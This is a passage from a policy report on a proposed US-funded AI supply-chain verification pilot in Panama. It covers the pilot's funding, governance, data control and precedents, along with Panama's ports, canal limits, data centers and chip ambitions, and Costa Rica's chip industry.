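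The department has no preferred technical standard for connecting to the systems of Panamanian customs or the Panama Canal Authority, the agency that runs the canal. Applicants had to propose one and justify it. That is reasonable for a pilot, because the builder can choose whatever works best in Panama. It may cause problems in the second phase, when the department wants to extend the system to other countries. If the connections suit only Panamanian software, the builder will have to redo much of the work in each new country. But applicants had to plan for both phases, which gave them a reason to choose a widely used standard.

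The department also does not require a Spanish-language platform or a team that can work in Spanish, which is strange because it expects the builder to train Panamanian officials until they can use the tool independently.

### Earlier systems of this kind

The State Department describes the project as the first of its kind. The combination of parts may be new, but companies and governments have tried most of them before, and one company already runs a related system in Panama.

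Biometric Update's *BigBear.ai deploys biometric cargo security system in Panama* describes a platform that BigBear.ai, a US technology company, developed with the holding company Narval and its subsidiary International Shipping Compliance (ISC). The platform uses biometric checks to link each driver to a vehicle and a container, creating a record of who had the cargo at each point. Panama Transshipment Group, the country's largest logistics operator, has started using it. In a question to the State Department, an applicant said that "ISC" already verifies chain of custody on Panama's "Dry Canal", the overland route between the two oceans. This is very likely the same system. The applicant asked whether the project would build on it or start from scratch, and the department left both options open.

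The BigBear.ai system is some evidence that custody tracking can work in Panama when a large operator wants it. But the article relies on the companies' own statements and gives no figures on time saved or contraband found. The system also deals with a narrower problem, since customs can't learn who made the chips in a container from a record of who drove it.

Digital credentials could help with that. These are signed statements, such as a chip manufacturer's statement that it made a certain part at a certain plant, which a customs officer can check without phoning the manufacturer. *The Provenance Chain Network*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a government-backed project to build a reference version of such a system for microelectronic parts. The company Transmute has worked on credentials for raw material imports under a series of contracts with the Department of Homeland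 Security, including a technical demonstration with US customs, according to EnvZone's *Transmute Executes Phase 5 Contract with US DHS S&T Silicon Valley Innovation*, a company announcement. So the Panama builder would not have to invent the technology, but getting hundreds of mines, chip plants and assemblers to issue credentials for everything they sell would be much harder than running a demonstration.

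Recommendations on supply-chain traceability published by NIST include shared global identifiers and US standards that are compatible with international ones. They also stress database security. The advice on identifiers and standards is useful for Panama, where the choice of standards is still open. Security matters because a database showing the location of every large shipment of AI chips would be very attractive to thieves and foreign intelligence services.

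Trusted-trader programs are the closest precedent for the registry and the Fast Lane. The United States started the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism in 2001, and many other countries have since created their own programs. Companies apply, describe their security practices and accept visits from customs officers. In return, customs inspects their cargo less often and moves it to the front of the line for inspection. The programs have lasted, which suggests that companies value these benefits.

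They have also had problems that could recur in Panama. Smugglers have hidden drugs in the trucks of trusted companies because officers search them less. Customs agencies can limit this by continuing to inspect some trusted cargo at random, though this gives up some of the time saved. The US program had been running for more than fifteen years when, in 2017, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that US customs' data were too unreliable to show whether members were getting the main benefit, faster treatment.

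The Panama registry would also judge companies mainly by their shipments, whereas traditional programs look at how a company operates. Shipment data are more current and harder to improve just for an inspector's visit. But they show little about whether a warehouse vets its staff or locks its doors, so the two approaches would probably work better together.

TradeLens is the more worrying precedent. The Danish shipping line Maersk and the US technology company IBM launched it in 2018 so that carriers, ports, customs agencies and cargo owners could share documents and track containers. It used a blockchain, a tamper-evident log that several parties hold copies of. Several of Maersk's largest rivals joined, including MSC and CMA CGM, but Maersk and IBM announced in November 2022 that they would close it. It went offline in early 2023. Maersk said the platform itself was viable but had never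 achieved the full industry cooperation it needed to make business sense.

Rival shipping lines had been wary from the start of a platform partly owned by Maersk, their competitor. The Panama system could face a similar problem, because some carriers and governments may not want the US government to have a role in a database of their cargo. Chinese shipping lines would be especially unlikely to contribute, and without their data, the log of any container that travelled on their ships would have a gap.

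Customs agencies that take part in the State Department's project can promise faster release, which TradeLens, as a private platform, could not do on its own. The project also covers only AI-related goods from a limited number of large companies, so it could be useful without the whole shipping industry taking part. TradeLens also connected to existing software, so doing that again will help less than it might seem. The harder task is to persuade enough customs agencies to honor the Fast Lane that shippers find it worth sharing their data, before the US money for the pilot runs out.

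## Who pays for, builds and controls the Panama system

The United States plans to pay for the Panama pilot. An American company, nonprofit or university would build it, and the State Department would approve each stage. Panama's customs officers would still decide which cargo to release, but the department has not said what other powers Panama would have. As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have announced a builder or published an agreement on how to carry out the project.

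### The money

The U.S. Department of State set these terms in its call for proposals:

| Item | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| Total funding | About $50 million for both phases, if funds are available |
| Awards | One to three, each between $1 million and $50 million |
| Length | 24 months, or up to 36 with a strong justification |
| Application deadline | August 20, 2026 |
| Planned start | September 30, 2026 (one applicant gives October 1) |
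| Notice to unsuccessful applicants | By November 30, 2026 |

The $50 million covers both phases, so not all of it is for Panama. Applicants had to give a fixed budget for Panama and a rough estimate for the countries that follow. A builder that spent $30 million on the pilot, for example, would have $20 million left for all the other countries combined. The awards go to American organizations, so the Panamanian government might not receive any cash.

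Accounts differ on whether the $50 million has been committed. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), a June report by the Indian news agency IANS, described it as "committed". The department's own announcement in August, as quoted by PYMNTS, said that the department, working with Congress, "seeks to commit up to $50 million".

Congress has probably already appropriated this money, however. The U.S. Department of State labels it "CHIPS/ITSI" for fiscal years 2023 and 2025. ITSI is the International Technology Security and Innovation Fund, the department's share of CHIPS and Science Act funding. If so, the department doesn't need a new law to pay for the pilot, and "working with Congress" most likely means consulting the appropriations committees, which the department normally has to notify before it commits foreign assistance money.

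The listing on the government's grants website shows expected funding of $0. Bureaucracy Times' *Inside the Proposed $50 Million Silicon Highway* (2026) says the discrepancy needs clarification but doesn't prove that the program had no funding. The explanation is probably clerical. The U.S. Department of State left the field blank when it posted the call on July 1, and the blank may have become a zero in the August version.

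### Where the project stands

The competition ran for about seven weeks, but the U.S. State Department did not issue a press release about it until August 12, which was the last day for questions and eight days before the deadline. One applicant asked for an extension to September 8 because it needed time to assemble partners in several countries, and the department refused. The short notice probably favored companies that already had partners in Panama.

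The department planned to start work on September 30, less than six weeks after applications closed. It may have chosen that date for budget reasons, because the US fiscal year ends that day and some uncommitted money expires. It gave itself another two months to notify unsuccessful applicants, which suggests it knew the decision might come late.

Bureaucracy Times looked for an award and, as of November 17, had not verified a recipient, a legal commitment of funds or the start of work. The U.S. Department of State listing still named no recipient at the end of November, but the grants website advertises competitions and doesn't normally name winners. Public spending records can also appear weeks after an award, so the department may have chosen a builder without announcing it.

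There is also no public sign that Congress has objected. The Senate Appropriations Committee came closest to giving a congressional view when it requested a strategy covering Pax Silica, but that request neither approves nor blocks the pilot.

An implementing agreement with Panama would be more informative than an award, because it would probably have to settle what data Panama shares and with whom. No such agreement appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Pax Silica Declaration, which Panama signed, is a poor substitute because it isn't binding and contains nothing specific about customs data.

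### Who makes the decisions

| Decision | Who makes it |
| --- | --- |
| Which applicant wins | Helberg, as Under Secretary |
| Which foreign organizations take part | State Department |
| Whether each new stage of work can begin | State Department |
| What the builder tells the public about the project | The builder, with State Department approval |
| Which countries join in Phase 2 | State Department, in consultation with the builder |
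| Whether to release or inspect cargo in Panama | Panamanian customs |
| Who can see the stored data | Not specified |

A panel of US government experts scores the applications, but its scores are advisory. Helberg makes the final choice and can also consider foreign policy priorities, so the highest-scoring proposal may not win.

Foreign companies and government bodies can join only as partners of an American lead organization. The department must approve every foreign participant and every organization that receives part of the money from the lead. It could use this power to keep Chinese companies out of the project or to reject a Panamanian company that the builder wanted.

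The U.S. State Department chose a cooperative agreement, which lets it take a substantial part in running the project. One applicant asked why it wasn't using a purchasing contract, as agencies usually do when they buy something for their own use. The department replied that the platform is for the shared benefit of Panama and other partners. That answer is reasonable, but the choice also gives unsuccessful applicants fewer ways to challenge the result, because the Government Accountability Office, which hears protests over federal contracts, generally does not hear them over cooperative agreements.

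The builder can recover its costs but cannot make a profit on the award. A company might still want the job because it could later sell the publicly funded software to other customs agencies. Under US grant rules, the recipient normally owns the software it develops, while the federal government keeps a free license to use it for federal purposes.

Panama has no comparable right under the terms published so far. It would presumably want its own license, so that its customs service could keep using the software if the builder went bankrupt or raised its prices.

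### What Panama would do

The department says it and its partners will "jointly build" the project, and PYMNTS reports that it wants to develop the pilot with Panama's ports and customs bodies. In the call, however, Panamanian agencies appear mainly as users. The builder would connect the platform to the systems used by customs and the port authorities, then train their staff to use it independently. None of the published terms gives these bodies a vote on the design.

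Customs has the strongest position because the Fast Lane depends on its cooperation. Bureaucracy Times notes that the proposal gives the AI no legal authority to approve or reject cargo, and that customs decisions remain subject to national law. Panamanian customs could ignore the scores if it didn't trust them, and the pilot would then have little effect.

The Panama Canal Authority's role is much less clear. It isn't named in the call and comes up only in an applicant's question about technical standards. Panama's constitution gives the authority considerable autonomy, so a minister's support for the project may not be enough to get the authority's data.

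Port operators would supply records of when containers arrive and leave, and perhaps x-ray images. They had little opportunity to show whether they wanted to, because the U.S. State Department asked applicants not to collect letters of interest from private companies in the partner countries and said it would not consider any. This is odd because the scoring criteria reward applicants for identifying local partners and explaining how they will win support. The department gave no reason, but it may have wanted to stop applicants from competing for exclusive endorsements.

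The department also expects to advise on "burden sharing by foreign partners", so Panama may have to contribute staff, equipment or money. The department has not published an amount.

A Panamanian agency that accepted part of the award might also face unrelated political conditions. Current US foreign assistance rules restrict recipients' activities related to abortion, gender and diversity programs, and the State Department says they apply to foreign governments and state-owned bodies. Customs could probably avoid most of these restrictions by using the platform without taking any of the money, but the exact effect would depend on the award's terms.

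### Who would hold the data

The department has not said where the platform would store its data, who would run it, how long it would keep records or whether other US agencies could search them. These details matter to Panama because the database could show what foreign companies are shipping, to whom and at what price.

The American builder would have to obey US court orders for any data it held, in many cases even if the data were on a server in Panama. US grant rules also let the federal government obtain and use data that a recipient produces under an award. That rule could plausibly cover the platform's risk scores. It is less likely to cover manifests that shipping lines had already filed with Panama, because the builder would have collected them, not produced them. The award or an agreement with Panama could settle the question.

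The department warns that a competitor's logistics system "may be leveraged for economic coercion and national advantage". A Panamanian official could have the same worry about an American system, particularly since President Trump repeatedly threatened in 2025 to take back the canal.

The department says the platform will connect to existing systems instead of replacing them. Panamanian customs would then keep its own records, but the builder or US officials might still hold copies. Panama could limit this by keeping the full records in its own systems and sending the platform only what it needs for each check. But some checks need a lot of past data. For instance, a suspiciously low price for a server is easier to recognize when compared with thousands of earlier invoices.

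Bureaucracy Times found no complete public framework for human review, correction or appeals. If a US company's software gave a shipment the wrong score and the cargo was delayed, the importer could complain to Panamanian customs, but officers there might not be able to explain or correct the score. An agreement with Panama would need to give customs access to the reasons for each score and the power to change it.

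### Conflicts of interest

The department relies mainly on disclosure to address the risk that a logistics company could build the system and then score its competitors' cargo. Disclosure would help the department choose a builder, but it wouldn't stop a company from using what it learned about a rival's customers. Independent audits and a ban on commercial use of the data would do more to prevent that, but it is not yet known whether the award will include them.

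The selection process has stricter rules. Scoring panel members must certify that they have no conflict of interest, and the U.S. State Department excludes anyone who can't. The department also told applicants that it had given no company material guidance in private.

Applicants had reason to ask, because a possible competitor was already working in Panama. BigBear.ai and Panama's Narval Group announced their cargo security platform in August 2025, before Pax Silica existed. GovCon Exec's *BigBear.ai, Narval Release Next-Gen Cargo Security Solution in Panama* reports that the companies planned to expand it regionally and globally. BigBear.ai's chief executive, Kevin McAleenan, ran US Customs and Border Protection during Trump's first term. BigBear.ai has since bought some assets of CargoSeer, an Israeli customs technology company, for about $5 million.

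BigBear.ai would therefore be a strong candidate if it applied, especially since the department gives credit for experience in the country. But Bureaucracy Times found no evidence that any company behind the existing platform applied for federal money or was promised any. It did find a filing that disclosed $80,000 in lobbying income from BigBear.ai but mentioned neither Pax Silica nor the State Department. These facts show relevant experience and connections, but they are far from evidence of favoritism.

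The existing platform could also count against a new award. Applicants had to acknowledge similar work and explain how they would avoid duplicating it. If the winner mostly paid for more of what BigBear.ai and Narval already do, the US money would add little. The case for public funding is stronger for work that one private logistics company can't easily arrange, such as getting several countries' customs agencies to recognize the same trusted shippers.

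### Phase 2 and the list of 21

The organizations that win the first awards would also carry out Phase 2, without a second competition. If the pilot succeeds, the U.S. State Department expects to choose the additional countries about 12 months into the project, which would be around October 2027 under the original schedule. Panama would continue to benefit during Phase 2.

A 24-month project would leave only about a year to negotiate with other governments, connect their systems and train their staff. The decision on whether to expand would come at about the same time as the midterm evaluation, which is an internal review. The department could therefore expand the platform before anyone had completed the final evaluation of whether it works. The department has not published a definition of success for the pilot.

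The U.S. Department of State lists 21 "priority countries and economies" for the project:

- **Americas:** Costa Rica and Panama
- **Europe:** Finland, Greece, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom
- **Middle East and Central Asia:** Israel, Kazakhstan, Qatar, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates
- **Asia-Pacific:** Australia, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam

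Costa Rica's place on the list makes it eligible for Phase 2 but doesn't guarantee it a role or money. Applicants could propose it, and the department could still choose others. Its border with Panama is an advantage, since goods already move between the two countries by truck. But Taiwan or South Korea might be more useful if the department wants to check AI hardware near the factories that make it.

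Because El Salvador is not on the list, the builder couldn't set up the system there unless the department changed the terms. When an applicant asked about working in Nigeria, the department replied that activities are limited to the countries and economies on the list. However, this rule limits where the project works and does not appear to exclude Salvadoran companies' goods from checks in Panama.

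El Salvador's absence from the list of 21 names is weak evidence about its standing in Pax Silica, because the list is not a record of members. It also omits Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands, all of which IANS names among June's new signatories, and it includes Taiwan, which most lists of signatories leave out.

The department may have left El Salvador out because it drew up the list before it expected the country to join. The call mentions sixteen partner economies, fewer than there were after the June summit, so the department probably wrote much of the text before then. It must already have expected Costa Rica, Greece, Kazakhstan and Panama to join, since all four are on the list. The department could have added El Salvador when it reissued the call on August 14, but it also left the outdated "sixteen" unchanged, so it may not have reviewed that part of the text.

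### Paying for it after the pilot

The department wants money from outside the US government to sustain the platform after the pilot ends. Applicants had to explain how this would work, and their answers were worth 10 of the 100 points. They could earn another five by contributing at least $25,000 from other sources. That minimum is 0.05% of a $50 million award, so earning the extra points is very little evidence of whether anyone is willing to pay for the system long term.

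Panama's government could pay, or the builder could charge the companies that use the platform. The department already allows user fees during the project, as long as they count as project income and not as profit.

The cost per shipment would depend heavily on how many companies joined. If the platform cost $5 million a year to run, a made-up figure, and handled 10,000 shipments a year, the average fee would be $500. That is trivial for a cargo of AI servers worth tens of millions of dollars, but 1% of the value of a $50,000 container of minerals. With only 1,000 shipments, the fee would rise to $5,000, and most mineral exporters would probably stay away.

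Fees would also create a conflict of interest. If the builder earned money from each trusted shipper, it would have a reason to accept doubtful companies and keep them on the registry. Panama could avoid this by charging for every shipment the system checks, whether or not it passes, or by leaving decisions about the registry to customs.

Panama might need a plan for these costs before the 24 months are over. The department does not have to renew the award, and its terms allow it to end an award early if the project no longer serves the department's priorities.

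## Panama's ports, air cargo, data centers and chip plans

Panama offers Pax Silica one of the world's main shipping routes, Central America's busiest container ports and a very large free trade zone, all of which existed long before the initiative. How much AI cargo uses them is less clear, since advanced chips usually travel by air, mostly on routes that avoid Panama. The country also wants data centers and chip plants, but those plans are at a much earlier stage.

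### Ships and containers

The Panama Canal had its best year for revenue between October 2025 and September 2026. The Panama Canal Authority earned about $6.6 billion and ships made 13,951 transits, 4.1% more than the previous year, according to preliminary figures in Newsroom Panama's *$6.6 Billion in the Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Energy cargo and container ships accounted for much of the growth.

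La Estrella de Panamá's *Canal de Panamá cierra año fiscal 2026 con 12,635 tránsitos de buques* (2026) gives a lower count of 12,635 transits, which probably leaves out small vessels. That is just under 35 ships a day, matching the average through June in Reuters' *Panama Canal to cap daily transits, anticipating severe El Niño* (2026). La Estrella de Panamá's later count for October 2026, in *El Canal de Panamá arranca el año fiscal 2027 con 1,029 tránsitos* (2026), covers only large ships.

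Estimates of how much American trade depends on the canal also differ. *Latin America’s Role in De-Risking Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts it at about 14% of US seaborne trade. In *Secure supply chains for the US run through its closest neighbors*, Restrepo and Cassinelli (2025) write that 40% of US trade passes through the canal. The second figure can't be right as written, because ships carry less than half of US trade by value and nearly all of that cargo would have to use the canal. Restrepo and Cassinelli probably meant 40% of US container traffic, a figure that US officials often quote.

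The ports at the two ends of the canal handled 4.9 million TEU in the first half of 2026, 1.8% more than a year earlier. A TEU is the space of one 20-foot container. MundoMaritimo's *Puertos de Panamá movilizaron 4,9 millones de TEUs durante el primer semestre* (2026) gives the maritime authority's figures for the five main terminals:

| Terminal | Coast | TEU, January to June 2026 | Change from 2025 |
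| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manzanillo International Terminal | Atlantic | 1,610,841 | +23.1% |
| Balboa | Pacific | 1,143,984 | −11.9% |
| Colón Container Terminal | Atlantic | 981,246 | +19.8% |
| PSA Panama | Pacific | 742,238 | +5.4% |
| Cristóbal | Atlantic | 409,685 | −34.9% |

That is about 3 million TEU on the Atlantic side and 1.9 million on the Pacific side. Balboa and Cristóbal lost traffic after a court ruling in January led to a change of operators. The other terminals took on the diverted cargo, according to Newsroom Panama's *The Rise of Some Terminals in Panama Compensates for the Decline* (2026). This is good evidence that Panama can keep containers moving when one or two terminals are disrupted.

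Central American ports handled 15.2 million TEU in 2025, according to La Prensa's *Los puertos centroamericanos movilizaron 15.2 millones de TEU* (2026). Panama probably handled close to two-thirds of that, judging from its traffic in the first half of the year.

### Transshipment and re-export

Nearly 90% of the container traffic at the five terminals in Panama is transshipment, in which containers move from one ship to another on their way elsewhere.

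Suppose a South Korean factory sends a container of cooling equipment to a data center in Barranquilla, on Colombia's Caribbean coast. A large ship unloads it at Balboa along with thousands of other containers. A train takes it across the country, and a smaller ship carries it to Colombia. Shipping lines work this way because sending a large ship to every small port would cost too much. The container stays sealed and never formally enters the Panamanian market.

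Ports normally count a transshipped container twice, once when it comes off one ship and again when it goes onto the next. The 4.35 million TEU of transshipment in the first half of 2026 therefore represents at most about 2.2 million TEU of actual containers.

Re-exporting is different because a company in Panama buys the goods and resells them. A wholesaler in the Colón Free Zone, near the canal's Atlantic entrance, might buy 5,000 laptops from Asia, store them, and sell them in small lots to shops in Honduras and Ecuador. The wholesaler pays no import duty on goods that leave the country again. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Panama Country Commercial Guide* describes the zone as the second largest of its kind in the world. The zone's combined imports and re-exports peaked at around $30 billion in 2012, then fell as Venezuelan customers ran short of dollars and Colombia raised duties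 on clothing and shoes.

The free zone would be a hard test for the Panama pilot because wholesalers repack goods there. It would also be a convenient place to disguise where restricted goods came from. A pilot that covered only sealed containers would be easier to run but would miss some of the riskiest cargo.

Panama's air freight business is much smaller. Tocumen airport, outside Panama City, is mainly a passenger hub, although the delivery company DHL bases a regional cargo airline there. The airport handled roughly 200,000 tonnes of cargo a year in the early 2020s, less than a tenth of Miami's total.

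### How much AI cargo passes through?

Helberg's plan for the pilot assumes that Pax Silica members already ship valuable AI products through Panama. The traffic figures can't show whether they do. A TEU is counted the same way whether it holds servers or shoes, and the canal's 521 million "tons" for the year measure the internal volume of ships, not the weight or type of their cargo.

Customs statistics are more useful because they have separate codes for computers, chips and chipmaking machines. But countries normally exclude goods that are only passing through, so transshipped servers would not appear in Panama's imports or exports. US import statistics show whether goods arrived by ship or plane and at which port, but not the route they took. A rough estimate would still be possible, because servers that travelled by sea from Taiwan to Houston, for example, very probably used the canal.

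Freight costs suggest that such an estimate would be low for advanced hardware. At $6 per kilogram, flying a $300,000 server that weighs 130 kilograms from Taiwan to Texas costs about $800. A ship would take around four weeks longer. If the owner could rent out the server's eight chips for $2 an hour each, that delay would lose them more than $10,000 in income. These prices are illustrative, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of ten before sending the server by sea made financial sense.

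A large cargo plane could carry more than 700 of these servers. It would normally fly across the North Pacific, far from Panama, perhaps stopping in Alaska for fuel. Many other servers for American data centers are trucked from factories in Mexico. Chipmaking machines are also valuable enough to ship by air, and most of their buyers are in East Asia, the United States and Europe.

Heavy goods are a different matter. Refined copper is worth roughly $15 a kilogram, so air freight at $6 would add 40% to its cost. A large transformer can weigh 200 tonnes, too much for ordinary cargo planes. The table gives the likely routes, based on where companies make and use these goods:

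| Cargo | Usual transport | Likely use of Panama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced chips and AI servers | Plane, or truck from Mexico | Small, mostly for Latin American buyers |
| Chipmaking machines | Mostly plane | Very small |
| Transformers from South Korea | Ship | Large for the US Gulf and East Coasts |
| Cooling units and generators from Asia | Mostly ship | Large for the same coasts |
| Chilean copper and lithium | Ship | Large for the eastern US and Europe, none for Asia |

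The last row matters because China buys much of Chile's copper and lithium, and those shipments cross the Pacific without using the canal. If Pax Silica led Chilean companies to sell more to American and European buyers, more of this cargo would pass through Panama. That depends mainly on whether the US and Europe build enough refineries and battery plants to use the copper and lithium, and Panama can't influence that.

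Panama is therefore well placed to handle the AI supply chain's heavy goods, but not the advanced chips that Washington most wants to police. Heavy equipment such as 200-tonne transformers is unlikely to be smuggled to China. Verification could still help with minerals, whose buyers may want proof that no Chinese company refined them. But if the pilot's builder focuses on advanced chips, it may not find enough shipments in Panama to test the system properly.

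### Limits on the canal and ports

The Panama Canal uses fresh water to raise ships through locks to Gatún Lake and lower them on the other side, and each transit releases millions of liters. MarineLink's *What El Niño's Return Means for Panama Canal Transits* (2026) explains that the canal depends on two reservoirs, Gatún and Alajuela. Both shrink when El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, brings drier weather to Panama.

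In the drought of 2023 and 2024, the authority cut daily transits to as few as 22, compared with a capacity of around 40. Some ships waited for weeks, while operators of others paid millions of dollars at auction to cross sooner. The drought also ended the system in which most ships crossed in the order they arrived. Newsroom Panama's *Panama Canal Sees El Nino Slowing Transits Next Year* (2026) traces today's system of advance bookings and auctions to the drought.

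El Niño returned in 2026, with milder effects so far. In May the canal authority told Reuters it did not plan to restrict transits that year. By August, rainfall was down 34% and the flow of water into the canal's watershed was down 44%, according to Newsroom Panama's *Because of El Niño and a Rainfall Deficit, the Panama Canal Reduces* (2026). The authority then announced limits of 34 ships a day from September 4 and 32 from September 15.

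Conditions improved in the fall, and in November the authority raised the number of daily booking slots from 33 to 34 (Schuler, 2026, *Panama Canal Raises Daily Transit Capacity as Water Conditions Improve*). It also restored the maximum draft, or how deep a ship can sit in the water, to 50 feet in the larger locks. But November was the driest on record, and the limit will fall to 49 feet on December 27 (Schuler, 2026, *Panama Canal Cuts Draft Limit After Record-Low November Rainfall*). A large container ship may have to carry a few hundred fewer containers to sit a foot higher in the water. The greater risk is in early 2027, because the dry season is about to start and the lakes have missed some of the rain that usually fills them beforehand.

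Container lines usually cope with these limits better than other shipping companies because they run fixed schedules and can book well ahead. Companies that ship minerals in bulk often arrange voyages at shorter notice, so a drought would tend to hit some of the AI-related cargo for which the canal is most useful.

Some evidence suggests that importers are already avoiding the canal. La Estrella de Panamá reported that ships were waiting almost 38 hours at the end of September. In the newspaper's *Puerto de Los Ángeles logra récord por desvío del Canal de Panamá* (2026), an official at the Port of Los Angeles said that importers were choosing the shorter route from China to save fuel and avoid delays in Panama. That explanation is plausible, though a little suspect because the port has an interest in attracting cargo. The Fast Lane would not shorten the queue for the locks.

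The authority's long-term answer is a new reservoir on the Río Indio, west of the canal, with a tunnel to carry its water to Gatún Lake. In early 2025 the authority estimated the cost at about $1.6 billion and planned to finish in the early 2030s. The reservoir would flood the homes of roughly 2,000 people, and opposition to it was one of the causes of nationwide protests in April 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Even on schedule, the reservoir will come years too late for the Panama pilot.

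La Estrella de Panamá's *Puertos panameños rozan su capacidad y ACP proyecta más de 15 millones* (2026) reports that the ports are also close to capacity and that the canal authority expects traffic to exceed 15 million TEU within a decade, about 50% more than now. The authority wants to build at Corozal on the Pacific side and Telfers on the Atlantic side. These projects would increase Panama's capacity more than faster paperwork would, but they are a response to ordinary trade growth and don't depend on Pax Silica.

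### Cables, data centers and power

Panama's geography helps with data traffic too. Submarine cables land on both coasts, and land cables connect them across the narrow isthmus. Google's Curie cable, which links California and Chile, already had a branch to Panama years before Pax Silica.

Good connections make Panama a reasonable place for data centers that serve nearby countries, where users notice delays. They matter less for AI training, which can take place far from users as long as there is enough cheap electricity.

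IFX, which sells network and cloud services across Latin America, mostly plans investments of the first kind. *IFX refuerza liderazgo en Panamá con mayor inversión* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the company will invest $33 million in Panama, out of more than $400 million across the region for data centers, fiber-optic cables, cloud services and cybersecurity. Another $6 million is reportedly for El Salvador.

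Panama's share of the regional plan, which Williams (2026) in *Central America Business* calls a bet on AI data centers, would not buy much AI hardware. The $33 million would pay for 110 AI servers at $300,000 each, slightly fewer than in the hypothetical shipment to Texas, with nothing left for buildings, power or cables. The largest AI data centers have tens of thousands of servers. IFX's money could improve services for Panamanian banks and government agencies, but it won't make Panama a significant supplier of computing power to other Pax Silica members.

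Panama's peak electricity demand is a little over 2,000 megawatts, so one 100-megawatt data center would add nearly 5%. Hydropower supplies more than half of the country's electricity in most years, which keeps emissions low but exposes the grid to the same droughts that affect the canal. A 670-megawatt gas plant that opened in 2024 makes shortages less likely, although it runs on imported fuel. A data center company would probably want a long-term power contract before committing to a project of that size.

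### The AI strategy

In September 2026, Panama presented its AI strategy in New York to executives from companies including Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple and Anthropic. Adolfo Fábrega, who heads the government's digital innovation agency, describes the meeting in Newsroom Panama's *What do the AI Giants See in Panama?* (2026). Panama wants to become a regional example of how to use large AI models rather than compete in building them, and it invited the companies to test their products there.

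The government already uses AI in remote medical consultations and in services for citizens, including some that use Google's Gemini models. Fábrega presented the country's late start as an advantage, because "being so far behind makes it easier for us to reach 100% digital". Agencies without old computer systems don't have to replace them, but an agency with few digital records also has little data for an AI system to use until someone creates those records.

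Panama also pitched itself as a site for large data centers and chip investment. Fábrega called the meeting with Anthropic very good, but the article reports no investment or agreement from any of the companies. So far, the strategy is to become a good customer for foreign AI. That fits the Declaration's offer of access to trusted technology, though Panama was already using Google's models without the State Department's help.

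Both the IFX plan and the New York meeting came after Panama joined Pax Silica, but little evidence suggests that membership caused either. IFX is investing across Latin America, most of which lies outside the initiative. The meeting took place during a forum of the Council of the Americas, a business organization, where President José Raúl Mulino was promoting Panama to investors in general. Newsroom Panama's account doesn't mention Pax Silica. Membership may have made some executives more willing to listen, but that would be hard to detect.

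### Plans for a chip industry

Panama's attempt to enter chip production also predates Pax Silica. In July 2023, the Biden administration announced a partnership with Panama to study the country's possible role in the chip supply chain. The State Department's ITSI fund paid for the partnership. In April 2024, President Laurentino Cortizo set up a commission to write a national strategy for microelectronics and semiconductors. Later that year, the State Department and the Inter-American Development Bank started a regional program to expand chip assembly, testing and packaging, beginning with Mexico, Panama and Costa Rica.

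When CSIS reviewed these efforts in August 2025, Panama had no significant chip production, its strategy was still a draft without a release date, and US spending cuts had put the ITSI fund in doubt. Even if a company had decided to build a plant on the day Panama joined Pax Silica, the plant would probably not be running by December 2026, because building and equipping one usually takes a couple of years.

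The Panama pilot appears to draw on the same fund, which would mean that at least part of the fund still exists. But this $50 million will pay to check chips that other countries make, rather than to help Panama package its own. This suggests Washington now values Panama mainly for its logistics, though it could still support a chip plant separately.

Panama does have advantages for such a plant. Finished chips are easy to fly out, and CSIS counts 16 free trade zones in the country, with six more under development. Panama also offers tax incentives to multinational companies, uses the US dollar and belongs to a World Trade Organization agreement that removes tariffs on many technology products. But none of these advantages helps much without engineers and technicians, and the US Department of Commerce lists an undereducated workforce among the obstacles to foreign investment. Companies that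 package chips also need specialized suppliers nearby, which are slow to appear in a country that has no plant yet.

CSIS thinks Panama could take on some of the more labor-intensive packaging work if it invests in training, but sees more promise in final integration and distribution, which means putting finished chips into electronic products and sending them to customers. For example, a company in a free zone could import partly assembled servers, install chips and memory, and test them for buyers in Colombia or Peru. This is less ambitious than a packaging plant, but it needs fewer specialists and makes better use of the ports and airport.

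## Costa Rica's chip industry and technology services

Costa Rica has already done the chip work that Panama hopes to attract. Factories there assembled and tested chips, including processors for data-center servers, for most of the years since the late 1990s, and local engineers still help design them. Helberg's reported phrase, "logistics, infrastructure and digital services", doesn't cover this experience. It is more accurate now than it would have been in 2024, however, because both companies that assembled chips in Costa Rica decided in 2025 to move that work elsewhere.

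### From wafer to finished chip

A chip factory produces wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold dozens or hundreds of identical chips. An assembly, testing and packaging plant turns them into parts that a server manufacturer can use. For a server processor, the steps are roughly these:

1. Machines touch each chip on the wafer with fine probes to find out which ones work.
2. A saw or laser cuts the wafer into separate chips, and the plant discards the faulty ones.
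3. Machines attach each good chip to a substrate, a small board that links the chip's microscopic contacts to the larger ones on a computer's main board.
4. The plant seals the chip and adds a metal lid that carries away heat.
5. Testing machines run the finished processor at different temperatures and voltages, then sort it by speed.

These plants cost far less than chip factories, which is one reason Costa Rica specialized in them. Government officials quoted in The Tico Times' *Costa Rica's Growing Role in the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) said the country focuses mainly on this last stage, while the United States handles design and East Asia does most of the fabrication.

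The most advanced AI chips need a kind of packaging that is harder to do, which places a processor and stacks of memory side by side on another piece of silicon. Most of the capacity for this packaging is in Taiwan. But AI servers also contain ordinary processors, which were Costa Rica's specialty. According to CINDE (2022), an investment promotion agency, the country tested and shipped a significant share of the server products that Intel sold worldwide.

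Washington wants more of this work done in the Americas because so much of it is done in East Asia. A chip fabricated in Arizona may have to cross the Pacific for packaging and then come back. If a war or blockade cut off Taiwan, an American factory could keep making wafers but might have too few places to send them for packaging. CSIS makes the case mainly for older, cheaper chips, a shortage of which cost US industries a great deal of revenue between 2020 and 2023. It also warns that if the large non-Chinese chipmakers don't invest in Latin America, Chinese companies probably will, to avoid US tariffs.

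### Intel's two departures

Intel announced its Costa Rican plant in 1996 and started production in 1998. Just before Intel first left the country, it accounted for 27% of Costa Rica's exports, according to the OECD's *Examining the domestic semiconductor ecosystem*. Its contribution to GDP never rose above 0.9%, probably because the plant imported most of its inputs.

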